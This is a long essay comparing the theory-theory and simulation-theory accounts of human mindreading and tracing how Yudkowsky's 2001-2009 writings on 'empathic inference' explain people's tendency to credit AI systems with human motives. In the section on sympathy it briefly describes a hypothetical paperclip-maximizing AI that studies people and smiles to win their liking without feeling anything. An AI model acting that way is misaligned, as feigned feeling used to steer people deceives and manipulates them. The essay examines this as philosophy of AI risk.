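# The empathic-inference claim in early AI risk writing and its debt to simulation theory

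## Two accounts of how people predict one another

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, used the term "empathic inference" for a way of predicting another mind in which a person configures their own brain to imitate it and takes the result as the prediction. He argued that people predict each other this way all the time, and that the same habit leads them to attribute human motives to AI systems. His description closely resembles simulation theory, one side of a dispute among philosophers and psychologists since the 1980s over how people understand each other.

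Mindreading is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to other people and predict from these what they will do. Some authors use "folk psychology", "theory of mind" or "mentalizing" for roughly the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who knows this about Steve can explain why he has just left the house, predict where he is going, and meet him there. Hardly anybody disputes that people can do this, but there is disagreement about how they do it.

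### The chocolate in the cupboard

Steve is easy to predict because he is right about where the bananas are. An observer could ignore his beliefs, assume that people who want bananas go where the bananas are, and predict him just as well. Psychologists therefore wanted a case in which this shortcut gives the wrong prediction, and Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic one in 1983.

In *The Mental Simulation Debate*, Martin Davies (1994) describes an experiment in which a child watches a puppet show. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and while he is away his mother moves it to the cupboard. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look when he comes back. Five-year-olds point to the box, but children aged three to four point to the cupboard, where the chocolate is.

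This is the false-belief task. The younger children's answer fits what the philosopher Robert Gordon calls "total projection", treating the other person as if they shared all of one's own beliefs. To predict correctly what Maxi will do, a child has to keep two locations for the chocolate in mind and work out his action from the wrong one. So an account of mindreading must at least explain how people get from someone's beliefs and desires, including false beliefs, to a prediction, and it should also explain why small children at first can't. Davies thought in 1994 that both sides of the dispute had a respectable explanation of the children's answers, so the task alone does not settle it.

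### Theory-theory

On one account, people read minds by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. The philosopher Adam Morton named this view "theory-theory" in 1980 to stress that "folk psychology is a theory" is itself a theory, and not obviously a true one. The knowledge consists of rough laws that connect what people perceive, believe and want with what they do. A typical law is that if someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then other things being equal they will decide on that action. Maxi wants his chocolate and believes that looking in the box will get it for him, so someone applying this law would predict that he will look in the box, regardless of where the chocolate really is.

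An obvious objection is that nobody remembers learning such laws, and few people could state them. Theory-theorists reply that people know the laws tacitly, as they know the grammar of their own language. A normal adult can judge whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to write down the rules, and linguists explain this by supposing that the speaker knows the rules tacitly. Explaining an ability by tacit knowledge was the standard strategy in cognitive science when the dispute began, so theory-theory began as the default view of mindreading. The 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) still describes theory-theory as mainstream in analytic philosophy.

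Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that each child builds it, including the concept of belief, as a scientist builds a theory, by collecting evidence, forming hypotheses and revising them when they fail. On their view, the three-year-old who points to the cupboard has a theory that doesn't properly account for false beliefs, and most children replace it with one that does by around the age of four.

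Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen, among others, think the core of the theory is inborn and sits in a module, a mental device that does one specialised job. In Jerry Fodor's fairly strict original description, from 1983, a module responds only to its own kind of input and works without access to the rest of what the person knows. Damage can also disable a module while leaving other abilities intact, which is why some psychologists have tried to explain autism by a fault in this one. Many defenders of the module allow that a child's surroundings trigger and tune it. But on this view the four-year-old succeeds with Maxi mostly because the module has matured, without the child discovering anything.

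A third group accepts the module but denies that it is inborn. Cecilia Heyes compares it to reading print, which people learn from their culture and then do quickly and without effort. If she is right, people in different cultures might have different folk psychologies.

These versions differ in how easily experience can correct a mistake. Someone who theorises like a scientist can meet an unfamiliar sort of creature, notice that the predictions fail, and change the theory. A module in Fodor's strict sense is much harder to correct this way, because it does not draw on what the person has learned elsewhere.

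### Simulation theory

An engineer who wants to know how a new aeroplane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from its specifications and an aerodynamics textbook, or she can put a model in a wind tunnel and watch. Stich and Nichols (1992) use this comparison in *Folk Psychology* to introduce the rival account, simulation theory. Theory-theorists think people predict each other by something like the calculation. Simulation theorists think people use a model, which they don't have to build because each person already has a working human mind.

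Historians of the subject find the general idea in David Hume's and Adam Smith's writing on sympathy, and in Theodor Lipps's work on *Einfühlung*, the German word usually translated as "empathy". The modern version dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published separate papers against theory-theory. Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989 and later wrote the fullest statement of the view, *Simulating Minds* (2006). All three deny that mindreading relies mainly on a stored theory, but beyond that they agree on less than one might expect.

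Gordon starts with how people predict their own behavior. To predict what you would do if you heard footsteps in the basement, you pretend that the footsteps are real and then decide what to do, drawing on your actual knowledge (a noise like that would be unlikely without an intruder) and your actual dislike of intruders. To predict someone else, you do the same after adjusting for the relevant differences between you. Gordon insists that the predictor imagines being the other person, much as an actor becomes a character, rather than picturing themselves in that person's situation.

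Goldman's model has three stages. The predictor simulates the other person's mental state, notices by introspection what state the simulation has produced, and judges that the other person is in that state. Gordon's account leaves out the introspection. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference. Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television, and I want to work out what he believes about Fido and television. On Goldman's model, I imagine believing what Tom believes, infer within the simulation that Fido enjoys watching television, recognise by introspection that this is a belief, and ascribe it to Tom. On Gordon's, I imagine being Tom and ask whether Fido enjoys watching television. From Tom's point of view the answer is yes, so I conclude that this is what Tom believes.

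Heal (2009), in *Replication and Functionalism*, first published in 1986, contrasts a "replicative strategy" with a "functional" one and argues that people use the replicative strategy. Goldman treats simulation theory as a hypothesis for psychologists to test, whereas Heal later says it is an *a priori* truth that simulation has a substantial role in understanding other people. *Rethinking Co-cognition*, which criticizes her view, agrees that this claim is different from anything the experiments address and warns that mixing the two produces only confusion. Heal also limits simulation to rational thinking, where one thought gives a reason for the next. If I want to know how a drug you have taken will make you feel, I need information about the drug, because imagining things from your side won't help me.

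### Offline simulation, step by step

Stich and Nichols, two of the mechanism's critics, give the clearest description of it. They begin with a simplified picture of how a person normally acts. The person has beliefs, which come from perception and inference, and desires, some of which come from bodily states such as thirst. A decision-making system uses these beliefs and desires to produce a decision, which the systems that control action then carry out.

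Suppose Frank is standing outside the Central Café, wants a beer and believes he can buy one inside. Anna is at home, not thirsty, and wants to predict what he will do. She first has to take her decision-making system "offline", disconnecting it from the systems that control her movements so that she doesn't act on what she decides. Then she feeds it a pretend desire for a beer and a pretend belief that the café sells it, neither of which she actually has at the moment. The system processes these inputs as it would real ones and produces a pretend decision to go in, which she attributes to Frank. She doesn't consult a law about what thirsty people do, and she may be aware only of the prediction.

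Anna also has to keep her own beliefs and desires out of the process, which takes effort. Simulation theorists call this quarantine. For example, someone who thinks candidate A is the obvious choice may have to predict how an acquaintance will vote. When they imagine being in the voting booth, they choose A. To predict the acquaintance's vote accurately, they have to recall what that person has said and how that person lives, and set aside their own preferences. When quarantine fails, the predictor attributes to the other person what the predictor would have thought or wanted. Simulation theorists therefore expect mindreaders to make many egocentric errors. They also think that we ascribe our own current states to others by default, and correct this only when we notice a difference that matters.

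The procedure is easy to write as a function. Let D be the process that turns beliefs b and desires d into a decision. The predictor has one such process, D_self, and the target, the person under prediction, has another, D_target. Then:

Prediction: D_self(b, d)

What the target decides: D_target(b, d)

Even if the predictor has the target's beliefs and desires exactly right, the predictor's result matches the target's only where their two functions agree. Goldman stated the same requirement in words in 1989. He wrote that a simulation can succeed without any theory if the process that drives it is the same as the target's, or relevantly similar, and starts from the same or relevantly similar states.

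In practice Anna has only estimates of what Frank believes and wants, so her prediction is really D_self(b′, d′). She can go wrong in two ways. Her estimates may be off, because she doesn't know enough about Frank or because her own desires have influenced them, and she can improve them by finding out more about him or trying harder to set her own views aside. Or D_self and D_target may differ, and then no amount of information about Frank's beliefs and desires will help, because she doesn't get from beliefs and desires to a decision the way he does. Heal's drug example can work like this, if the drug changes how a person gets from reasons to decisions. The functions may also match in some areas and differ in others. Two people may decide alike about beer and cafés but differently about revenge, and a predictor who has tested the match only on cafés has no reason to suspect the difference.

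Daniel Dennett raised a problem for simulation theory in 1987. Suppose I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask myself what I will do when the wind blows. My answer depends on what I know about bridges, so my "simulation" is using a theory. Dennett asked why pretending to have your beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that I need a theory to predict a bridge because it isn't relevantly similar to me, but other people are, so I can predict them by letting my own mind run.

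Frank Jackson argued in 1999 that if simulation depends on similarity, anyone who simulates must be assuming that people are psychologically alike, and that this assumption is a piece of theory. The usual answer, which I think is right, is that simulation works when the two minds are in fact alike, whether or not the predictor has thought about it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows the chemistry. This answer preserves simulation as a separate account, but it leaves the predictor with no built-in check on whether the two minds are alike.

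### Mr Crane and Mr Tees

An example from *The Simulation Heuristic*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1981), shows how differently the two accounts treat the same prediction. Kahneman and Tversky gave a group of students a story about Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a limousine to the airport to catch different flights due to leave at the same time. A traffic jam holds them up, and they arrive 30 minutes after the scheduled departure time. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time. Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. The students were asked which man was more upset.

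Ninety-six percent of the students answered Mr Tees. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the two men are in the same position, because both expected to miss their planes and both did.

A theory-theorist explains the answer by a law that the students know tacitly, something like "people who narrowly miss what they wanted are more upset, other things being equal, than people who miss it by a long way". Mr Tees missed by five minutes rather than thirty, so he is more upset. The law has to be about that specific, because a broader one, saying that people are upset when they don't get what they want or what they expected, would predict that both men are equally upset.

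According to simulation theory, the students need no such law. A student pretends to have wanted the flight and to have just heard that it left five minutes ago, and feels a twinge of what Mr Tees would feel. The student then does the same for Mr Crane, feels a weaker twinge, and so attributes the stronger feeling to Mr Tees. D now stands for whatever process turns a belief and a desire into an emotion, but the logic is the same as before, and so is the risk. If near misses did not bother Mr Tees as they bother the students, the students would all make the same mistake about him.

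The case fits simulation theory, and Gordon later used Mr Tees as an example himself, but it is poor evidence for the theory. Theory-theorists would expect the same near-unanimous answer if nearly everyone has learned that near misses hurt. The 96% also measures the students' agreement with each other rather than their accuracy, since Kahneman and Tversky had no real travellers whose feelings they could compare with the prediction. Their title uses "simulation" in a different sense, for the way the travellers imagine how they might have caught the plane, which is easier for Mr Tees because he missed it by only five minutes. They said very little about how the students reached their answer, and they called that answer a "stereotype", which if anything sounds more like stored knowledge.

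### Hybrid theories and the present state of the debate

Each account fits some cases. If I know that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, I can deduce that he is happy without imagining anything. But everyone can think of situations in which finding a dollar would not please him, and nobody seems to keep a mental list of them. Perhaps people spot these exceptions by putting themselves in his place.

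Considerations like these have led many participants to adopt hybrid theories, on which mindreading combines simulation with theory. Stich and Nichols set out in 1992 to show that simulation theory was very implausible, but by 2003 they were defending a hybrid in which a tacit theory is central and simulation helps in many cases. Goldman, who started from simulation theory, also defended a hybrid in *Simulating Minds*, on which people often simulate and theory fills the gaps. He asked "How often is often?" and said that it was too early to demand a precise answer. Heal's position also counts as a hybrid, given what she says about drugs.

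Replying to Davies in the 1990s, Heal accepted in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* that the dispute between the two accounts might turn out to be illusory, and thought this harder to rule out than he had suggested. In 1997, Stich and Nichols proposed that everyone stop using the term "simulation theory", arguing that it had come to cover too many different ideas.

The surveys confirm the shift towards combining the two accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2017 entry on simulation reports that many theorists now think neither account is enough on its own. Its 2021 companion entry adds critics who reject the terms of the debate. Some deny that people ordinarily understand each other by inferring hidden mental states, and others attribute the ability to practice with stories about why people act. Neither entry concludes that one account is right, and "hybrid" is such a loose label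 that theorists can agree on it without settling most of the details.

Gordon has not adopted a middle position. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025), he argues again that simulation takes fewer resources, because a brain that already has a system for planning its own actions doesn't need to store a general theory of systems like itself. He now puts even more emphasis on making no adjustment by default. When a woman steps around a puddle, I assume she did so because there was a puddle. I consider her beliefs only when that simple explanation fails, as it does with Maxi.

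Gordon's main target is a research programme by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who model how an observer infers the goal behind an action. They began from theory-theory, but on his reading they acknowledge that a simulation account would fit their data equally well. Saxe also told him in 2020 that she agrees with his point about the puddle, that most everyday explanations of action cite facts and those that cite beliefs are the exceptions. Gordon thinks this default follows from people using one planning system for themselves and for others, while a theory-theorist has to add it as an extra assumption.

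## What the early texts say, 2001 to 2009

In 2001, fifteen years after simulation theory was first proposed, Yudkowsky published a near-book-length work on making AI safe. He already argued that people wrongly expect AI systems to have human motives, but he attributed this mistake to inborn assumptions about minds. In the texts that set out the argument, the claim that people predict each other by consulting their own brains first appears in 2006, and the name "empathic inference" in 2008.

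### Instincts without limits

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed a design for an AI that would benefit people and not harm them. He devoted a long section to anthropomorphism, because he thought films about AI had taught people to worry about the wrong dangers.

Yudkowsky's main example is a punch on the nose. A human who is punched will usually hit back without thinking. A young AI has no such reflex, he argues, and might conclude only that it should avoid standing in the same place next time. To think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the human meant to harm it and that returning the punch would make people less likely to try again. He chose retaliation because it is easy to explain and recognise as human. He makes the same argument about selfishness and resentment of authority. Humans have these traits because they evolved, and he sees no reason to expect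 them in an AI unless its programmers put them there.

He attributes the expectation that the AI will hit back to anthropomorphism, which he writes comes from "certain automatic assumptions that humans are evolved to make" about other minds. These assumptions are accurate only for human minds. That did no harm while humans were the only intelligent beings around, so the instincts have no "built-in delimiters" to mark where they stop applying.

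Yudkowsky's explanation of the error does not yet involve self-modelling, because he doesn't describe anyone running their own mind in place of the AI's. An assumption such as "anyone who gets hit will want to hit back" is information about minds, and a person could apply it without consulting their own feelings about being hit. If anything, his explanation sounds like the version of theory-theory in which the core knowledge is inborn and held in a module. But he doesn't say enough to show that he held this view, and "automatic assumptions" could also loosely describe what happens when someone imagines taking the punch.

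He comes closest near the end of the section, where he warns that it is easy to make mistaken assumptions about AI "by reasoning from your human self", but he doesn't develop the remark. Yet just before it, he recommends something like self-modelling as a design method. People can talk themselves into believing that someone else will find a strange argument convincing, he says, so the only way to be really sure that a mind could reach a decision on its own is to reach it yourself. He therefore advises programmers to try to become a Friendly AI, as far as a human can. He concedes that this "sounds a little mystical", since a human could not become an AI without a complete change of cognitive architecture. In 2001, then, he treated one's own mind as both a misleading and an indispensable guide to an AI's, but five years later he was warning against using it at all.

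### Querying one's own brain

In an article for a journal of the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, Yudkowsky (2006) explains that any complex machinery in the human mind has to be universal among humans, a thesis known as psychic unity. People overlook this machinery because everyone has it, so a thunder god with thoughts and a temper looks like a simple explanation of lightning. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, are far simpler than anything with a mind, but they take much longer to explain.

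He adds that people "project our feelings outward", so that they see friendship in trees and anger in rocks. This is a step towards the later account, because what people attribute to the tree comes from their own feelings. But it still isn't a method of prediction, since the Norse storyteller in his example attributes anger to Thor without imagining being Thor to work out what Thor will do next.

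The method appears in Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in a draft dated 31 August 2006. He wrote it as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The chapter opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The first reason he gives for this mistake is anthropomorphism.

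He writes that humans evolved to model other humans, with whom they had to compete and cooperate. Because every powerful intelligence their ancestors met was human, they came to understand others "by placing ourselves in their shoes", since "that which needed to be modeled was similar to the modeler". He calls this "querying your own human brain" and later "self-brain-query".

The evolutionary story is the same as in 2001, but what evolved is now a procedure that uses the predictor's own brain rather than a set of assumptions about minds. The new version explains more. In 2001 he had to go through the human traits that people wrongly expect of an AI one at a time, but people who use their own brains to predict an AI will get human answers on every subject, including those nobody has warned them about.

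The draft also explains why people use empathic inference where they shouldn't. People who know only that something is an "intelligence" will still make predictions about it, because their brains automatically put themselves in its shoes. Yudkowsky thinks this may have contributed to the embarrassing history of AI research, in which people found it strangely easy to form beliefs about what a program would achieve. He also stresses that none of this requires conscious intent, and cites an experiment in which people who professed belief in a God quite unlike a human, or were told about a supercomputer quite unlike one, still pictured it in human terms.

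To show why the answers are unreliable, he asks the reader to imagine a map of all possible minds. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, and a slightly larger one around it contains all biological life. The rest of the map is minds in general, and the term "Artificial Intelligence" covers nearly all of it. The map lies within a still larger space of "optimization processes", his term for anything that steers towards particular outcomes, with or without a mind. Natural selection is in this larger space but outside the map. He says the size of this space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". However, the map only shows what is possible, and a developer might still build something close to the human corner.

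If people can't query their own brains about an AI, they need another way to predict it. Yudkowsky points out that engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand, even though no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will compute. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will certainly carry 30 tons, not predict the strength of every possible structure. This makes AI like Dennett's suspension bridge, which people can predict only with a theory.

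He worries about researchers who don't notice that they lack such a theory. In his scenario, they keep adding working algorithms without understanding how the combined system works, and still expect it to be friendly. He says their ignorance isn't deadly if they recognize it, but a false belief that the AI will be friendly leads them to switch it on.

### The coinage

Yudkowsky named the procedure in *Humans in Funny Suits*, a blog post of 30 July 2008. The title is a science-fiction fans' term for aliens who think like people, whatever their bodies look like, such as a crystal creature that thinks like an English speaker of the author's time.

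In the post, Yudkowsky imagines a reader who protests that he doesn't assume others are just like him: "Maybe I'm sad, and they happen to be angry!" The reader adds that they may also have different beliefs and a different personality. Yudkowsky replies that a brain is far too complex for the reader to model neuron by neuron. The reader can attempt a prediction only because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "you configure your own brain to imitate it". He holds in his own brain "the shadow of the other mind's anger and the shadow of its beliefs", and his brain uses these to produce the prediction.

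For example, suppose someone is furious with you and thinks you are "godless scum". You don't share the anger or the opinion. But you know that if you felt that way about someone, you would try to hurt them, so you expect this person to try to hurt you.

The reader is right that other people's beliefs b and desires d differ from his own, and he can adjust for this. But Yudkowsky argues that the reader still runs the adjusted beliefs and desires through his own version of the function D from the previous section, D_self, because it is the only such process he has. He therefore assumes, without noticing, that other minds work like his, even while he is careful not to assume that they share his opinions and moods.

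This is offline simulation, though Yudkowsky doesn't call it that. Like Anna when she predicts Frank, the predictor may not be aware of simulating, and Yudkowsky says the predictor may never think the words "What would I do in this situation?" The description is too short to show which version of simulation theory it most resembles. Imagining being the furious person would be Gordon's version, and noticing what the imagined fury makes you want would be Goldman's. Yudkowsky also doesn't mention quarantine here.

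The reply works better for beliefs and moods than for personality. Some differences in personality are just differences in what people want, but an impulsive person and a cautious one may make different decisions from the same beliefs and desires, in which case D differs between them. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that empathic inference works for humans "more or less".

He argues that empathic inference stops working for minds with emotions the predictor has never felt. He compares this to trying to see like an alien from a universe with four dimensions of space. Being told about the alien doesn't let you rearrange your visual cortex to see as it does. Likewise, an alien without a sense of humour wouldn't understand a Marx Brothers film. He warns against pitying that alien, since "you've never antled", a verb he made up for whatever it enjoys instead. More information about the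 target's beliefs and desires doesn't help in these cases, because the predictor lacks the mental machinery to simulate them.

In a discussion of the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, who supposedly have no emotions, one commenter under the post suggested that a human minus some feature is easier to imagine than a human with an extra one. Another answered that the scriptwriters had only managed a character who behaves like a human and then complains that it isn't logical. Yudkowsky had made the same observation in 2001, when he listed as a film cliché that all AIs behave like emotionally repressed humans. If people imagine other minds by running their own, this is roughly the mistake one would expect, because a writer can't take anger out of his own brain and so imagines someone who suppresses it.

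Yudkowsky also anticipates the objection that any mind able to build complex machines must have something like emotions. He points out that natural selection builds complex machines and has no emotions. But on his own 2006 map, natural selection is an optimization process and not a mind, so the example shows only that design can happen without emotions. It leaves open whether a mind can do without them.

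A third commenter complained that telling people not to assume aliens are like them is weak advice, because all they can do with it is become less certain about everything. The commenter thought it would help more to say in which situations, or about which features, people are most likely to be wrong. This criticism of the post seems fair, but it is less fair to the 2001 work, where Yudkowsky named particular traits and explained why humans have them.

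When Yudkowsky edited *Humans in Funny Suits* for a later book, he cut some of the science fiction but changed little more than punctuation in the paragraphs on empathic inference.

### The black box and the missing options

Five days after the coinage, on 4 August 2008, Yudkowsky published *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. The book edition begins by defining the core fallacy of anthropomorphism as expecting "the black box of your brain" to predict something whose causal structure is too different from a brain's. A black box is a system someone uses for its outputs without knowing how it works. People can therefore use their brains as models while knowing next to nothing about brains, which the previous post's phrase "gears you don't understand" had implied and "black box" makes explicit.

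The post also offers a reason the mistake is hard to see. Yudkowsky describes the brain as a search process that looks for solutions its owner would rank highly. Members of a tribe that knows food will soon run short might propose that each couple have only one child. They won't propose hopping everywhere on one leg or chewing off their own toes, because an efficient brain never produces these options, even to reject them.

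That is a good way to plan, but when the same brain has to predict something other than a person, it may never produce the option that turns out to be right. Yudkowsky thinks biologists made this mistake when they expected predators to limit their own breeding for the good of the group. His earlier texts explained why people expect humanlike behavior from things that aren't human, and here he adds an explanation of why the alternative doesn't occur to them.

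*Anthropomorphic Optimism* treats two different errors as one. The first, the optimism of the title, is to let your own preferences decide the prediction. You rank the possible outcomes by how much you would like them and forecast one from near the top. In the terms of simulation theory, this is a failure of quarantine, and people can reduce it by setting their own wishes aside. The second error is to use a search process that works differently from the target's, which setting wishes aside will not fix. A person forecasting what an AI will do could easily make both errors. Someone who has stopped hoping that the AI will be friendly has dealt with only the first, and may still imagine it as a human enemy.

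Yudkowsky doubts that pointing out the mistake does much good. He says that when people are told an AI won't necessarily work as they do, they keep their conclusion and find a new reason for it. He had made the same complaint in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote out a conversation he kept having. The other person first says that the AI will want to do some human thing because everyone does, then that the AI will see how useful it is, and then that an instinct for it would be more efficient.

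### Empathy and sympathy

Ordinary English uses "empathy" both for working out what someone feels and for feeling it with them. Yudkowsky separates the two in *Sympathetic Minds*, a post of 19 January 2009. He had already hinted at the distinction in *Humans in Funny Suits*, where he says that the predictor empathizes but perhaps doesn't sympathize.

He uses "empathy" only for prediction. A human who tried to understand brains the way people understand gravity or a car, by building a theory from scratch, would not get far in a lifetime. But each human has a very similar brain of their own, which can be forced to behave like the other one and used "as a hypothesis". Sympathy is smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt. Unlike prediction alone, it changes what a person wants. A soldier could use empathy without sympathy, imagining a frightened enemy's fear to work out where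 he will run and shoot him there.

Yudkowsky suggests that sympathy may have begun between mothers and children, or between siblings, and then spread to allies. He links it to mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. He thinks that because this mirroring already existed for empathy, evolution needed only a short step to produce sympathy. He offers this as a plausible story and gives no evidence for the order of events. He also says he is unsure whether sympathy is "on" by default in humans, so that people have to learn whom to exclude from it.

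Yudkowsky writes that humans predict other minds by empathy, but that this is "not the only possible way". He sees no reason why an AI should force its own mind into a human state to predict a human. It could build a separate model of the person, perhaps with different algorithms from its own, and watch what the model does. His example is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It would study how people react and do whatever makes them like it. It might smile, if smiling worked, without feeling anything like happiness.

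The AI that is punched in the 2001 text already reasons about people this way, without needing to know what anger feels like. It concludes that the collision was probably not a coincidence, infers that the human's goal was to punch it, and then asks what further goal the punch served.

A separate model of this sort is a simulation in the wind-tunnel sense, since the AI runs it and reads off the result. But the AI has to build the model from information about how humans work, whereas Anna could predict Frank with the brain she already had. On Goldman's criterion, the AI would be relying on a theory. If Yudkowsky is right about both humans and machines, an AI with a good theory of people could predict them accurately while they kept mistaking its mind for one like their own.

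The idea later got its own entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. In *Empathic Inference*, joaolkf defined it as everyday mindreading that uses "your own brain as reference", and described this as much less work than modelling the brain as a physical system and calculating what it will do. This claim is weaker and easier to defend than Yudkowsky's view that imitation is the only way a human can make sense of another brain. It is also close to Gordon's argument that simulation saves a brain from having to store a general theory.

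The wiki entry *Empathic inference* became more definite about machines. An early version said that an AI's values are independent of its intelligence. The final version says that an AI "will not have human-like motivations unless they are explicitly programmed in". In 2006 Yudkowsky had said only that people cannot assume an AI has such motivations. The final version also assumes that programmers write an AI's motivations in by hand.

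### The missing citations

Yudkowsky gives references for much of his argument. He relies on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides for psychic unity, recommending their 1992 essay "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" in 2001 and citing it again in 2006. The draft also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown on emotions that occur in every known culture, and the psychologists Paul Ekman and Dacher Keltner on the facial expressions that go with them. The experiment about God and the supercomputer comes from Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. But Yudkowsky gives no reference for the sentence where he says that people understand each other by placing themselves in each other's shoes.

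Yudkowsky does not name Gordon, Heal or Goldman in the 2001 reference list, among the works he cites on anthropomorphism in 2006, or in any of the three blog posts. The 2001 list does include *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences*, which has a short entry by Gordon on simulation and theory-theory, but the passage Yudkowsky quotes from the encyclopedia is about the visual cortex.

Neither the missing names nor the resemblance proves whether he borrowed the idea or came up with it independently. The basic idea is old and easy to arrive at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a commonsensical idea that simulation theorists developed into a theory. Another encyclopedia article, *Simulation Theory*, cites versions in Schopenhauer, Nietzsche and Quine, and quotes Kant, who wrote in 1787 that to represent a thinking being "I must put myself in his place".

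The mechanism premise is tacit only in a limited sense. Yudkowsky states it openly from August 2006 onwards, but doesn't mention that philosophers and psychologists had been arguing about it for twenty years. In the draft it appears between claims that carry citations, so a reader could easily assume it is equally well supported. In the posts he argues for it from the complexity of the brain, but he contrasts it with studying the brain as a physical system and doesn't mention theory-theory.

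### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky never sets the argument out in numbered steps. Put together from the texts, it runs as follows.

1. Mechanism premise: people predict one another by running their own brains as black-box models. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, the predictor can grasp another brain only because "you configure your own brain to imitate it".
2. Unity premise: human minds share their complex machinery because of how sexual species evolve. In the draft, Yudkowsky writes that such machinery is "necessarily universal within a sexually reproducing species".
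3. Similarity condition: empathic inference is reliable only so far as predictor and target work alike. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, a causal structure too unlike a human brain's gives the predictor "no license to expect any such thing".
4. Overextension premise: the habit runs automatically on anything taken to be a mind, including a machine. The draft has "your brain automatically putting itself in the shoes of the 'intelligence'".
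5. Difference premise: an AI need not share the human machinery. According to the draft, "Artificial Intelligence" refers to "a vastly greater space of possibilities" than "Homo sapiens" does.

Yudkowsky concludes that people will credit AI systems with human motives without good grounds. In the draft, he writes, "We cannot query our own brains for answers about nonhuman optimization processes".

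This conclusion makes a claim about psychology and a claim about evidence. The mechanism and overextension premises support the psychological claim, that people will predict an AI's behavior by feeding what they take to be its beliefs and goals into their own decision process. The similarity condition and the difference premise support the claim about evidence, that such a prediction may be wrong. The person works out D_self(b′, d′), the AI does D_AI(b, d), and nothing guarantees that the two functions agree. The unity premise explains why the same method works well enough between people.

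Even if all five premises are true, a prediction made this way could be correct. An AI might behave like a person in some respect because its developers made it that way, or because the behavior is useful to almost any agent. Yudkowsky gave an example of the second case in 2001. He wrote that any sufficiently intelligent AI, even one whose goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake, would discover that it is useful to cooperate with its approximate equals. Someone who expected that AI to cooperate because people do would be right for the wrong reason, and could no longer rely on the prediction once the AI had no equals.

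*Creating Friendly AI* already contains every premise except the mechanism premise, at least in outline, which makes four of the five. The glossary says that complex adaptations are common to all humans. The section on anthropomorphism says that instincts about minds are accurate only for human minds, that nothing stops them from running on other kinds of mind, and that AIs will be other kinds. Yudkowsky drew much the same conclusion from these premises in 2001 as he did later.

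The difference premise can also stand alone. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote in a 2003 paper on ethical issues in advanced AI that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. This claim about machines requires no account of how people read minds. Yudkowsky needs the mechanism premise because he also tries to explain why people find the claim so hard to keep in mind.

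## Using one's own brain as a black box

Yudkowsky supports the mechanism premise by appealing to the brain's complexity. That argument fits some versions of simulation theory better than others, so it matters which version he was describing.

### Which version of simulation theory

The paragraph that introduces empathic inference in *Humans in Funny Suits* quite closely follows the steps of offline simulation that Stich and Nichols set out.

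| Offline simulation | Yudkowsky's description |
|---|---|
| The predictor disconnects the decision-making system from action | No counterpart, though he says you may not be angry yourself |
| The predictor feeds in pretend beliefs and desires | You impose on your own brain the "shadow" of the other mind's anger and beliefs |
| The system processes them as usual | The shadow invokes "the same complex machinery that exists in the other person" |
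| The predictor attributes the result to the other person | You know that in that state you would try to hurt you, so you expect the other person to try |
| The predictor may notice only the prediction | You may never think "What would I do?", and you don't understand the gears |

Yudkowsky doesn't say what stops the predictor from acting on the simulated anger. He makes a stronger claim about the machinery than Stich and Nichols do. They say the two decision-making systems must be similar for the prediction to come out right. Yudkowsky includes the similarity in his description of the process, so that people run the same machinery as the person they are predicting. His description therefore assumes the unity premise, which needs its own evidence. People could still use their own brains as models if human brains differed a great deal, but they would predict each other badly.

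*Dreams of AI Design*, on the website Read the Sequences, uses even more mechanical language. In its account, you work out what a contemplative person would do by using your own brain "as a black box with the contemplativeness lever pulled" to predict a second black box, the other person.

Taken together, these texts are closest to Goldman's version of simulation theory. Heal says some simulation theorists, such as Goldman with his offline systems, make an empirical claim about mechanisms that work below the level of conscious thought. Others, including Heal herself, make a claim about how a person's abilities depend on one another. The texts describe brains as having levers and gears, which clearly fits Goldman's kind of claim. Heal also limits simulation to rational thinking, while Yudkowsky's levers include anger and contemplativeness.

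The match with Goldman isn't complete, because Yudkowsky never mentions introspection. Goldman insists that a simulation theory needs it, and *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* defends Gordon's version against him on this point. Goldman could accept Yudkowsky's claim that people have no inner sense of the black box at work, since Goldman's predictor introspects the resulting state and not the process that produced it.

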